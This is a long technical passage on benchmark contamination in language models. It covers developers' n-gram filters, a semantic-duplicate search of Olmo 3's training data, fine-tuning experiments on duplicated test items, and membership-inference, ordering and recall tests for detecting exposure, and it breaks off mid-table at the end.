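The 13-word rule dates back at least to GPT-3 in 2020 and is still common. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods that developers disclosed for nine releases up to late 2025. Developers matched runs of 13 words for Olmo 3 and two Qwen releases, 10 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 20 words for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI matched substrings. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for similar meaning, and it gave no details.

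Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a more recent procedure. According to an online summary of the card, Anthropic filters test items out of the whole corpus and finds test images with perceptual hashes, short codes that barely change when an image is resized or recompressed. Anthropic expects some items to get through, because public benchmarks draw on code, papers and exams that circulate widely, so it also checks the model's outputs. For SWE-bench, Claude compares each fix with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the model memorized it, discounting any overlap a competent programmer would produce anyway. *Section 6*, a summary from the same site, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up however strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious fixes. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't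 resolve its doubts about contamination.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists deduplication and classification among the ways the company cleaned its data. It has no separate section on decontamination, although the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both had one.

*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the canary string of a benchmark called BIG-bench. Their developers evidently didn't remove every document that contained the string, although canary strings should be the easiest thing to filter.

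A case from July 2026 involved both paraphrases and translations. A German consortium had released Soofi S, an open model whose training data included reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the report on the model, disclosed that this dataset also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a hard science exam, including its best-known subset, GPQA Diamond. Some were in English and some in machine-translated German. GPQA has no practice questions, but the site that hosts it labels the whole exam "train" by default, and the consortium's software had selected data by label. The same mistake had let in three other benchmarks, which the team had not used to evaluate the model.

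The team had not noticed the leaked questions during training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent over the stage that included them, but it rose gradually, and scores on some unaffected tests rose by similar amounts. People outside the project found the questions by reading the published dataset. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that project members took this as evidence that openness works. That seems fair, since outsiders could not have found the questions in a closed dataset.

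The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and removed the affected questions from the dataset. It now checks each benchmark's data against a list based on the original publication, and searches the final training mixture for n-grams from its tests. The list addresses the actual mistake, but the n-gram search would probably have missed most of the leaked questions, because they were paraphrases and translations.

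### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, from embeddings to judge, on Olmo 3's training data. They searched all of the post-training data and a random 1 percent of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. Computing the embeddings took two days on eight high-end processors. At that speed, embedding the full pretraining corpus on the same processors would take more than six months.

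They looked for items from four benchmarks: MBPP; CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems; ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles; and MuSR, from which they used murder mysteries in which the model must name the killer.

Their definition of a semantic duplicate is broad and includes any training item where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a problem about finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the exercise becomes a case of that problem.

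The search also found a Chinese translation of the nine-word exercise above. It was a comment in a code file asking for a dictionary sorted by value, and the file had one line of Python that does this. Another match, for an exercise on the volume of a sphere, was a function apparently written in C. It contains the expression 4/3, which C rounds down to 1, so the function returns the wrong volume. The judge had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions, so a document could count as a duplicate even if its answer was wrong.

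A Gemini model compared every programming problem with 100 passages from each of five training datasets to find duplicates. These were either the 100 most similar passages or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1 percent. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that the first one classified as duplicates. Similarity scores alone would not have identified duplicates reliably. Almost no pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates, the proportion rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and even above 0.8 it was only 60 to 85 percent.

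All of the MBPP problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 75.9 percent of the 468 CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how far the search went, since only 28.4 percent of those problems had a duplicate as their single closest match. The team found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries.

Spiesberger and colleagues found verbatim copies of at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. An ordinary n-gram search of that data should have caught them, so the developers probably misapplied their filter. The developers have since fixed the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage, and the team think the copies probably caused this rise. The score had risen by more than twice as much in the previous stage, from 18 percent, though the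 team found no copies in that stage's data.

### How far to trust the judge

To validate the judge, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs the team had labelled as the same problem. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of any kind of non-duplicate. Because the judge missed more than it wrongly accepted, the team describes its counts as lower bounds.

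That reasoning works only if duplicates are common among the candidates. The judge accepted 4.5 percent of unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors are independent, it would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99 percent of the time, so a test item could easily be counted as having a duplicate when it has none. Such errors could not produce the MBPP result, because about 40 percent of the random sample of close matches were duplicates.

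The CodeForces result is less secure. The team confirmed 1,150 pairs out of as many as 234,000 candidates, or about 0.5 percent. A false-positive rate of 0.5 percent would produce that many, and a validation with 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind is too small to rule that out. The recheck by the stronger model should have removed many errors, but its instructions were looser than the team's definition, because a pair counted if the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. Many of the duplicates are surely real, but 76 percent may not be a lower bound.

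The team then applied developers' filters to the confirmed pairs and measured how many each would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word match, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

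No single method removed more than about 6.5 percent, largely because the definition is so broad. When a model sorted the pairs by type, 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of a sample of the MBPP pairs were different problems that the same algorithm solves, like the ferry and the bakery. A search for shared wording isn't meant to find these, and a developer may not want to delete them.

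The filters also do badly on a narrow definition that counts only near copies, paraphrases and translations, including those into another programming language. These made up about 27 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs. Even if everything the filters removed had been of these kinds, all the methods together would have caught only about 40 percent of them for CodeForces and 2 percent for MBPP.

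### Training on the duplicates

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model on duplicates of one half. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written out the reasoning for each training item. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark that served as a control:

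| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | New stories with the same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, with ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
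| MBPP, with HumanEval | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even when the model had trained on exact copies of the seen half. Those copies didn't include the unseen mysteries, so the model must have learned something about how to solve mysteries of this kind. Exact copies of MBPP exercises mainly helped with those same exercises, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves. The 7.2-point MBPP gain on unseen items is only about one and a half standard errors, treating the two scores as independent. Paraphrases helped little on ZebraLogic, and a version that also shuffled the clues and changed the categories lowered the score to about 28 percent. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data, which makes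 these results hard to interpret.

The team also fine-tuned the model on the closest passages that were not duplicates. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score, which the team takes as evidence that training on a similar topic isn't enough to raise scores. The evidence is weak for MuSR, because the highest similarity between any mystery and any training passage was only about 0.4, so the model was not trained on anything very similar.

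A further experiment used a more realistic dose. Since about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of passages were duplicates of a given MBPP item, the team estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any one item. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, three base models scored as follows on the 125 unseen mysteries:

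| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training, a statistically significant difference for all three models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse. After five passes, the clean version had scored 57.4 percent and the version trained on duplicates 56.5 percent.

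The dose Spiesberger and colleagues used may be too high, though they call it conservative. MBPP's test set has 257 exercises, so a rate of 4 in 10,000 for each would make about a tenth of all training examples duplicates of some MBPP exercise, unless many examples match several exercises at once. MBPP is also an unusual source for the rate, because beginners' exercises are so common in code. The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment is good evidence that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on a whole benchmark, but it doesn't show that duplicates raised any published MuSR score.

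### When practice counts as contamination

The objection that practice on similar problems isn't cheating applies here too. None of the fine-tuning examples duplicated an unseen mystery, so the gain on the unseen half came from practice. A developer could reasonably reply that the model is now better at murder mysteries and the higher score reflects that.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept some of this. They note that developers may want to include every common task in the training data, and that models may be useful even if they generalise poorly. But they argue that the score then shouldn't be taken as a measure of general reasoning. Their argument depends on whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmark. They use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where a model improves on a benchmark's unseen items but not on related benchmarks, and they cite the control scores as evidence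 that this happened.

Those controls are weak, as the team acknowledges. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24. A test this hard for the model could easily fail to show a real improvement in reasoning about crimes. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help. HumanEval is a much better control, since it and MBPP both test writing short Python functions, and the improvement did carry over to it. The HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the score on MBPP's unseen items. Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective in the experiment with the realistic dose.

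The study therefore gives strong evidence that duplicates can raise scores on items the model has never seen, but weaker evidence that the improvement is shallow. A better test would use controls that come from the same field and on which the model already scores well above chance, as the team recommends. It could also include a model trained on newly generated mysteries that don't duplicate any test item. If that model did equally well on the unseen half of the test, ordinary practice would explain the gain on those items, and duplicates would matter only for the items they copy.

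An evaluator can report the search results without settling this argument by giving two separate counts. The first should cover copies, paraphrases and translations of test items, which reveal the items themselves whether or not practice on similar problems is legitimate. The second should cover problems that only require the same method, and should include the definition used and a few examples, so that readers who consider these problems legitimate training material can exclude them.

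## Testing for exposure when the training data is closed

Nobody outside the company can search the training data of a closed model, so evaluators try to infer from the model's outputs whether a given text was in that data. Researchers call this membership inference. It relies on training raising the probability a model gives to the texts it trains on. However, a model can also give a text high probability because the text is easy to predict.

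### Likelihood scores

The simplest method flags any text on which the model's loss is low. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the hardest words. Their idea was that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their score, Min-K%, is the mean log-probability of a text's least likely tokens:

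Min-K%(x) = (1/|M|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in M

Here M is the set containing the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |M| is their number. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so for a text of ten tokens the score averages the lowest two. The following probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| Text | In the training data? | Two least likely tokens | Score |
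|---|---|---|---|
| "The old man gave his cello to a retired beekeeper" | No | cello (0.002), beekeeper (0.0005) | −6.9 |
| The same sentence | Yes, many times | cello (0.03), beekeeper (0.02) | −3.7 |
| "The train leaves the station at six in the morning" | No | train (0.02), leaves (0.04) | −3.6 |

An evaluator who flags every score above −5 would correctly flag the cello sentence after training, but would also flag the train sentence, which the model has never seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to make this mistake with texts made of common words.

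Researchers usually measure such methods by the AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Shi and colleagues built a test called WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all created before 2017, and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain loss.

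They then applied the method to GPT-3 and 100 copyrighted books. The method flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 percent of the books. They had chosen the threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. So in both experiments, the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones.

### Weak separation at pretraining scale

A model trained before 2023 will give low probabilities to the names and events of 2023. A method that appears to detect training data may therefore be detecting when a text was written. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by using the Pile, a public corpus whose creators had set aside a test portion from the same sources and period. They tried five methods, including plain loss and Min-K%, on models with up to 12 billion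 parameters that had been trained on the rest of the corpus.

The AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.56 for the largest model on the Pile as a whole, with Min-K% scoring 0.52. GitHub code was the only data on which any method exceeded 0.6. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) also found Min-K% weak when the seen and unseen texts came from the same period. Researchers are still proposing new likelihood scores, and *Gap-K%* (2026) describes Duan and colleagues' benchmark as the harder of the two it uses.

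Part of the explanation is that developers train on enormous corpora, typically in about one pass, which leaves little trace of any one document. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained on their data several times over, the methods worked better. Another part is that unseen texts usually share some wording with the training data. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word runs in the unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, and the figure for GitHub was 76.9 percent.

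The same overlap makes it unclear what counts as having seen a text. Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training documents, and the methods classified the altered copies as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had reported the opposite error, in which attacks classified close neighbours of training examples as training examples. An evaluator therefore can't rely on these methods to recognise a paraphrased test question, or to tell which version of a question was in the training data.

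In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the most powerful known attacks, which might have found a strong signal where weaker methods had not. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text in their data and some without, and checks which group the target model's loss resembles. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 for each attack. For target models trained on a single pass through their data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on model size.

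Repetition again made detection easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. These experiments suggest a limit on what methods that need less compute can achieve under similar conditions. Outside evaluators have to rely on such methods because they can't train even one copy of a leading commercial model, let alone 128.

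Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, reply that the methods do work if the evaluator tests many documents together. Averaging over many documents makes a small difference in scores easier to detect. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 means that seen documents score about 0.18 standard deviations higher than unseen ones. That difference is too small for judging one document, but the average over 500 documents has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so the same difference is about four standard errors. Averaging also makes every other difference between the two sets easier to detect. If the 500 documents are slightly older than the comparison texts, or written in slightly plainer language, that could produce the same four standard errors without any exposure.

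### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better scores cannot solve this problem. Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a text has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the text had been absent from the training data. This requires knowing how often models trained the same way but without the text would be flagged. Nobody outside the company can train such models, so researchers estimate the rate from other texts, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each way of choosing those texts.

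Texts from before and after the training cutoff differ in date as well as in likely exposure. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in date, but doesn't test exposure to older texts. The official cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected the source a year before it. An author might instead compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished, and publication changes the rest of the web.

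In the paper's example of this last point, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that includes Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on any part of the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan sites. This objection is serious in a copyright case, where it matters whether the developer copied the book. It is less serious for someone testing a model, because indirect exposure is also a problem for them.

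Zhang and colleagues accept evidence that includes a sound comparison group. Suppose a benchmark's author draws one marker at random from 1,000 possible strings and publishes only that one. An evaluator then ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the published marker, that marker is no more likely than any other to come first. Its chance of ranking in the top k of N is at most k/N, so a test that requires first place out of 1,000 has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent. This calculation doesn't require knowledge of the training data. They also accept statistical watermarks that an author hides in a text before publishing it, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

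### The ordering test

Most existing benchmarks have no such marker, but the order of their questions can serve the same purpose. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) join all the questions into one text in their published order and compute the probability the model assigns to that text. They then shuffle the questions many times and compute the probability for each new order.

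A model that has never seen the benchmark may still prefer some orders to others, for example those that put similar questions together. But if the authors shuffled the questions before publication, the published order is just one random order among many, and an unexposed model has no reason to favour it. A model that trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which. If b of the m shuffled orders get a higher probability than the published one, the p-value is

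p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

With 99 shuffles and the published order, there are 100 orders to compare. If no shuffle beats the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01, which is the chance that an unexposed model would rank the published order first. If three shuffles beat it, p is 0.04, and if 50 do, p is 0.51, which is no evidence of exposure. With m shuffles, p can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1), so a p of one in a million would take at least 999,999 shuffles.

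Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs less computation. They cut the benchmark into 50 blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

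The amount of exposure the test needs was measured using a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. All seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data gave p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. The three that appeared once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them. In a further experiment, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

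Oren and colleagues then applied their test to four public models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of exposure. The lowest of the 31 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. They treat this result as borderline. If the 31 tests were independent and no model had been exposed, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 3 percent.

The guarantee holds only if the published order is random. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and the team excluded 14 because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to benchmarks in many languages, with a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in all but one of the open models it tested. One flagged benchmark, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, even an unexposed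 model could assign that order a higher probability, so the result is weaker evidence than the threshold suggests.

The test also detects only copies of the file that keep its original order, so it misses a benchmark that a developer has split into separate questions and mixed with other training data. It would not have caught the paraphrased and translated GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data.

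### Prompted recall

An evaluator can also ask the model for the test item. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to extract details from the model being tested. It could change its questions, that model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's reply.

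The danger of this design is that the questioner gives away the answer. After each turn, a judge model therefore rated how much new information specific to the task had appeared. When a case looked like strong evidence of exposure, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published, one for each model:

| Model | What GPT-5 revealed | What the model produced |
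|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | The task's identifier and part of its description, about a missing username | The right file and method, and the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the subject of the change | The file, the method, four lines of code and the comment above them, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | The identifier only | Details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers |

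Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence of exposure. Nothing in the prompt described the problem, so the model must have learned the fix in training. The fix could have come from the benchmark or from the project's public history, but both contain the answer. GPT-5.2's answer is somewhat weaker evidence because the hint described most of the problem, and a good programmer might also have thought of checking the password.

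Claude's recall is impressive, but it does not show that Claude saw the fix. The fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so they were already in the public code before anyone wrote the fix. Claude had evidently trained on that source file, but a model attempting the task receives the old code anyway.

Together, the examples show that the models had been exposed to some answers, but not how many, because OpenAI did not publish a count of the tasks each model could recall. OpenAI also did not report testing the probe on tasks written after the models' training cutoffs, which would have shown how often it wrongly detects recall. When OpenAI ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

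A missing control matters more when the evaluator asks for something easy to guess. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) gave six models 513 MMLU questions, each with either one wrong option or one word of the question blanked out. They flagged a question if the model recovered the missing word exactly or at least half of the missing option. They flagged 72.5 percent of questions on average and call this strong evidence of memorization.

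They compared that figure with random guessing, which would almost never find the missing word. But models learn by predicting missing words, and often succeed on texts they have never seen. The right comparison would have been with the models' performance on new questions in the same style. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the models remembered the missing word or inferred it from context.

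### What later training does to the signal

Most people use models that have been through post-training, and some of that training can hide earlier exposure. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and several methods could detect the exposure. They then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean problems. All ten detection methods became less accurate, but the model still scored about 5 percentage points higher than one that had never seen the questions.

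Detection was close to guessing when the team instead fine-tuned an advanced reasoning model on benchmark questions as the last step of training. The model became more confident both on those questions and on similar ones it had not seen, so there was little difference to detect. A developer could therefore inflate a score this way with little risk of outsiders finding out.

### Black-box audits

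Likelihood scores and the ordering test require the probability of each token, which commercial providers increasingly withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that requires only the model's text. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and records the next token it produces, then repeats the request with excerpts from three similar documents placed in front.

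If the model has not seen the collection, the excerpts mostly correct its wrong predictions. A model that has seen it already gets many tokens right from memory, and the excerpts more often make those predictions wrong. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one document from the training data, 11 predictions went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, for a score of 0.85. In an unseen patent, 1 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, for a score of 0.09.

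Lau and colleagues tested 11 open models whose training data is public, using 100 documents from each collection and at most 16 positions in each. The audit detected 116 of 129 collections that had been in the training data and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that had not. Min-K% detected 16 at a similar rate of false alarms. The signal mostly persisted after ordinary instruction tuning and preference training, but the team reported no results for the kind of reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues studied.

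Most of the unseen collections were newer than the seen ones, so the audit could have been detecting differences in date rather than exposure. Lau and colleagues checked this with a classifier that used only the documents and no foundation model. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the audit, so dates and style gave some indication of which collections had been seen.

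They then fine-tuned a small model on GSM8K, on a set of programming exercises, on both, or on neither. The two sets look completely different, but the audit separated them only when the model had trained on just one of them, which scored higher. In a larger experiment with randomly assigned training data, the AUC was 0.86. This is good evidence that the score responds to exposure, although fine-tuning on a few small collections leaves a stronger trace than pretraining does.

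The audit failed on the commercial models it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, which made their scores meaningless. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia text it had almost certainly trained on and 0.48 on Reddit posts from 2026, which it could not have seen. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models predict so many tokens correctly without help that few are left to change. All five audits cost at most $133.

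### How many flagged items are false alarms

The audit is much less accurate for single documents. With a threshold that flags 5 percent of unseen documents, it catches 17.3 percent of seen ones. The best method in the same comparison, which uses token probabilities, catches 35 percent. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common exposure is. If a share b of the items were in the training data, and the method flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, the proportion of flags that are false alarms is

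(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bt]

For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, assuming that these rates carry over to test questions:

| Questions in the training data | Correct flags, black-box audit | False alarms | Share of flags that are false | Share for the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 97% | 93% |
| 100 | 17 | 45 | 72% | 56% |
| 500 | 87 | 25 | 22% | 13% |

When a tenth of the questions were in the training data, nearly three quarters of the flagged questions were not in it. Removing the flagged questions from the benchmark would discard 45 questions that were not in the training data and leave 83 that were. Flags for whole collections are more reliable, but if only one collection in ten was in the training data, about a third of those flags would still be false. These figures assume a 5 percent false-positive rate, and nobody knows the real rate for a closed model.

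### What each result allows an evaluator to conclude

A very low p-value on the ordering test is good evidence that the model trained on the benchmark file, if the published order was random and the evaluator has corrected for the number of benchmarks tested. The file may have contained only the questions, so the evaluator still has to check whether the training data also included the answers. Benchmark authors can make the test much more useful by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

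When a model reproduces a long and distinctive answer that the prompt didn't reveal, the evaluator can conclude that the answer was in the training data and exclude the item. The evaluator learns little about the other items, though, since models can recall some training texts and not others. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how easily their attack detected it.

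A raised likelihood score justifies further investigation, such as asking the developer to search its corpus. It justifies excluding individual questions or accusing the developer only if the evaluator also has a comparison group of questions that differs from the benchmark by chance alone. The benchmark's author can create this group by writing twice as many questions as needed and publishing a randomly chosen half.

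If none of the methods finds anything, the evaluator has learned very little about exposure. A clean result on the ordering test means the training data is unlikely to contain many word-for-word copies of the file, at least for models like those Oren and colleagues trained. It can't rule out a single copy, a translation, or training on the questions in a different order. An accurate report would state that the tests found no sign of exposure and give the number of copies each could have detected.

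## Estimating how much exposure raised a score, and reporting it

To find out how exposure to a test question during training changed a model's score, an evaluator needs to compare the model with one that never saw the question. Exposure alone doesn't establish that the score is wrong, because the model might have answered correctly anyway or forgotten the question by the end of training.

### The exposure effect

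The exposure effect is the difference between the score of a model that trained on test material and the score of an otherwise identical model that didn't. Over n test items,

effect = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ(exposed) − Yᵢ(unexposed))

Here Yᵢ is 1 if the model passes item i and 0 if it fails. If the exposed model passes 80 of 100 items and its unexposed twin passes 74, the effect is 6 percentage points. For a released model, only one of the two scores exists, because nobody trained the twin.

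Developers often compare one model's scores on different items instead. OpenAI's report on GPT-3 divided benchmark questions into "clean" and "dirty" ones, depending on whether they shared wording with the training data. Meta used a similar method for Llama 3 and estimated gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. As with CLIP and the sketches, the exposed questions may also be easier for other reasons. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which items a model sees in training.

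### Thousands of copies of a maths test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of exposure on scores using MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Its test set has 5,000 problems with solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. The team pretrained language models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of this test set. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so all models of one size trained on the same number of tokens. The models then wrote out full solutions, and software checked the final answers.

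Scores stayed close to those of unexposed models with up to 10 copies, but jumped almost to the maximum near 100 copies. A hundred copies is a very large dose for such small models, making up about 2 percent of the training tokens for the largest and 21 percent for the smallest.

The loss on the test solutions fell much sooner. The team fitted a curve to the loss of the unexposed models and extended it to unlimited computing power. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the curve's limit. An extrapolation from five small models is shaky, but the contrast with the scores is useful because it shows that exposure can change a model's probabilities long before it changes how many problems the model solves.

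The gains depended on the exact problems. The team reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and separately changed the numbers and answers without changing the wording. In the listed results, which go up to 316 copies, no model solved more than 0.04 percent of the altered problems. Unexposed models of this size also score about zero, so the exposure had almost no mathematical skill to build on.

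Further training weakened the models' memorization of the test solutions. Training on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, lowered the loss on those solutions for unexposed models and raised it for heavily exposed ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models exposed to fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those exposed to more. Yet on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The exposed models were apparently getting better at maths while losing their memorized solutions. If a model's test score drops after training on legitimate practice problems, exposure may therefore have inflated the earlier score.

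Scores also depended on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly exposed models and cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40.

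Long solutions suffered most, because a model has to pick the right token at every step to reproduce one. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, a solution of 100 tokens comes out intact 37 percent of the time and one of 400 tokens only 2 percent of the time. In practice the steps usually get easier along the way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token t is roughly

Lₜ = E + A·t^(−α)

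The chance of reproducing all T tokens is the exponential of minus the sum of these losses. If E is clearly above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, as happened only in heavily exposed models, the sum levels off and the model can reproduce solutions of almost any length.

### Answers that no skill can produce

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure on tasks that a model can't solve by reasoning. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, in Python or the database language SQL, each with a gap to fill from four displayed values. For example, a program might list every record whose value is at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list matches each task's arbitrary key to the correct value. The model sees the key, but nothing in the task reveals which value matches it. Software inserts the model's choice into the program,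 runs it on hidden data and compares the result with the correct output.

Singh then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. For each model and programming language, adapter A trained on the answers to half of the tasks and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Both also trained on equal amounts of other material. Every task therefore has one exposed result and one unexposed result from the same underlying model, and the effect is the average difference over the set of tasks F:

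τ = (1/|F|) Σ (Ȳ_f(exposed) − Ȳ_f(unexposed))

Ȳ_f is the share of 16 attempts at task f that succeeded. Singh repeated the measurement after paraphrasing the tasks, and again after renaming the data fields:

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | Effect, paraphrased | Effect, fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
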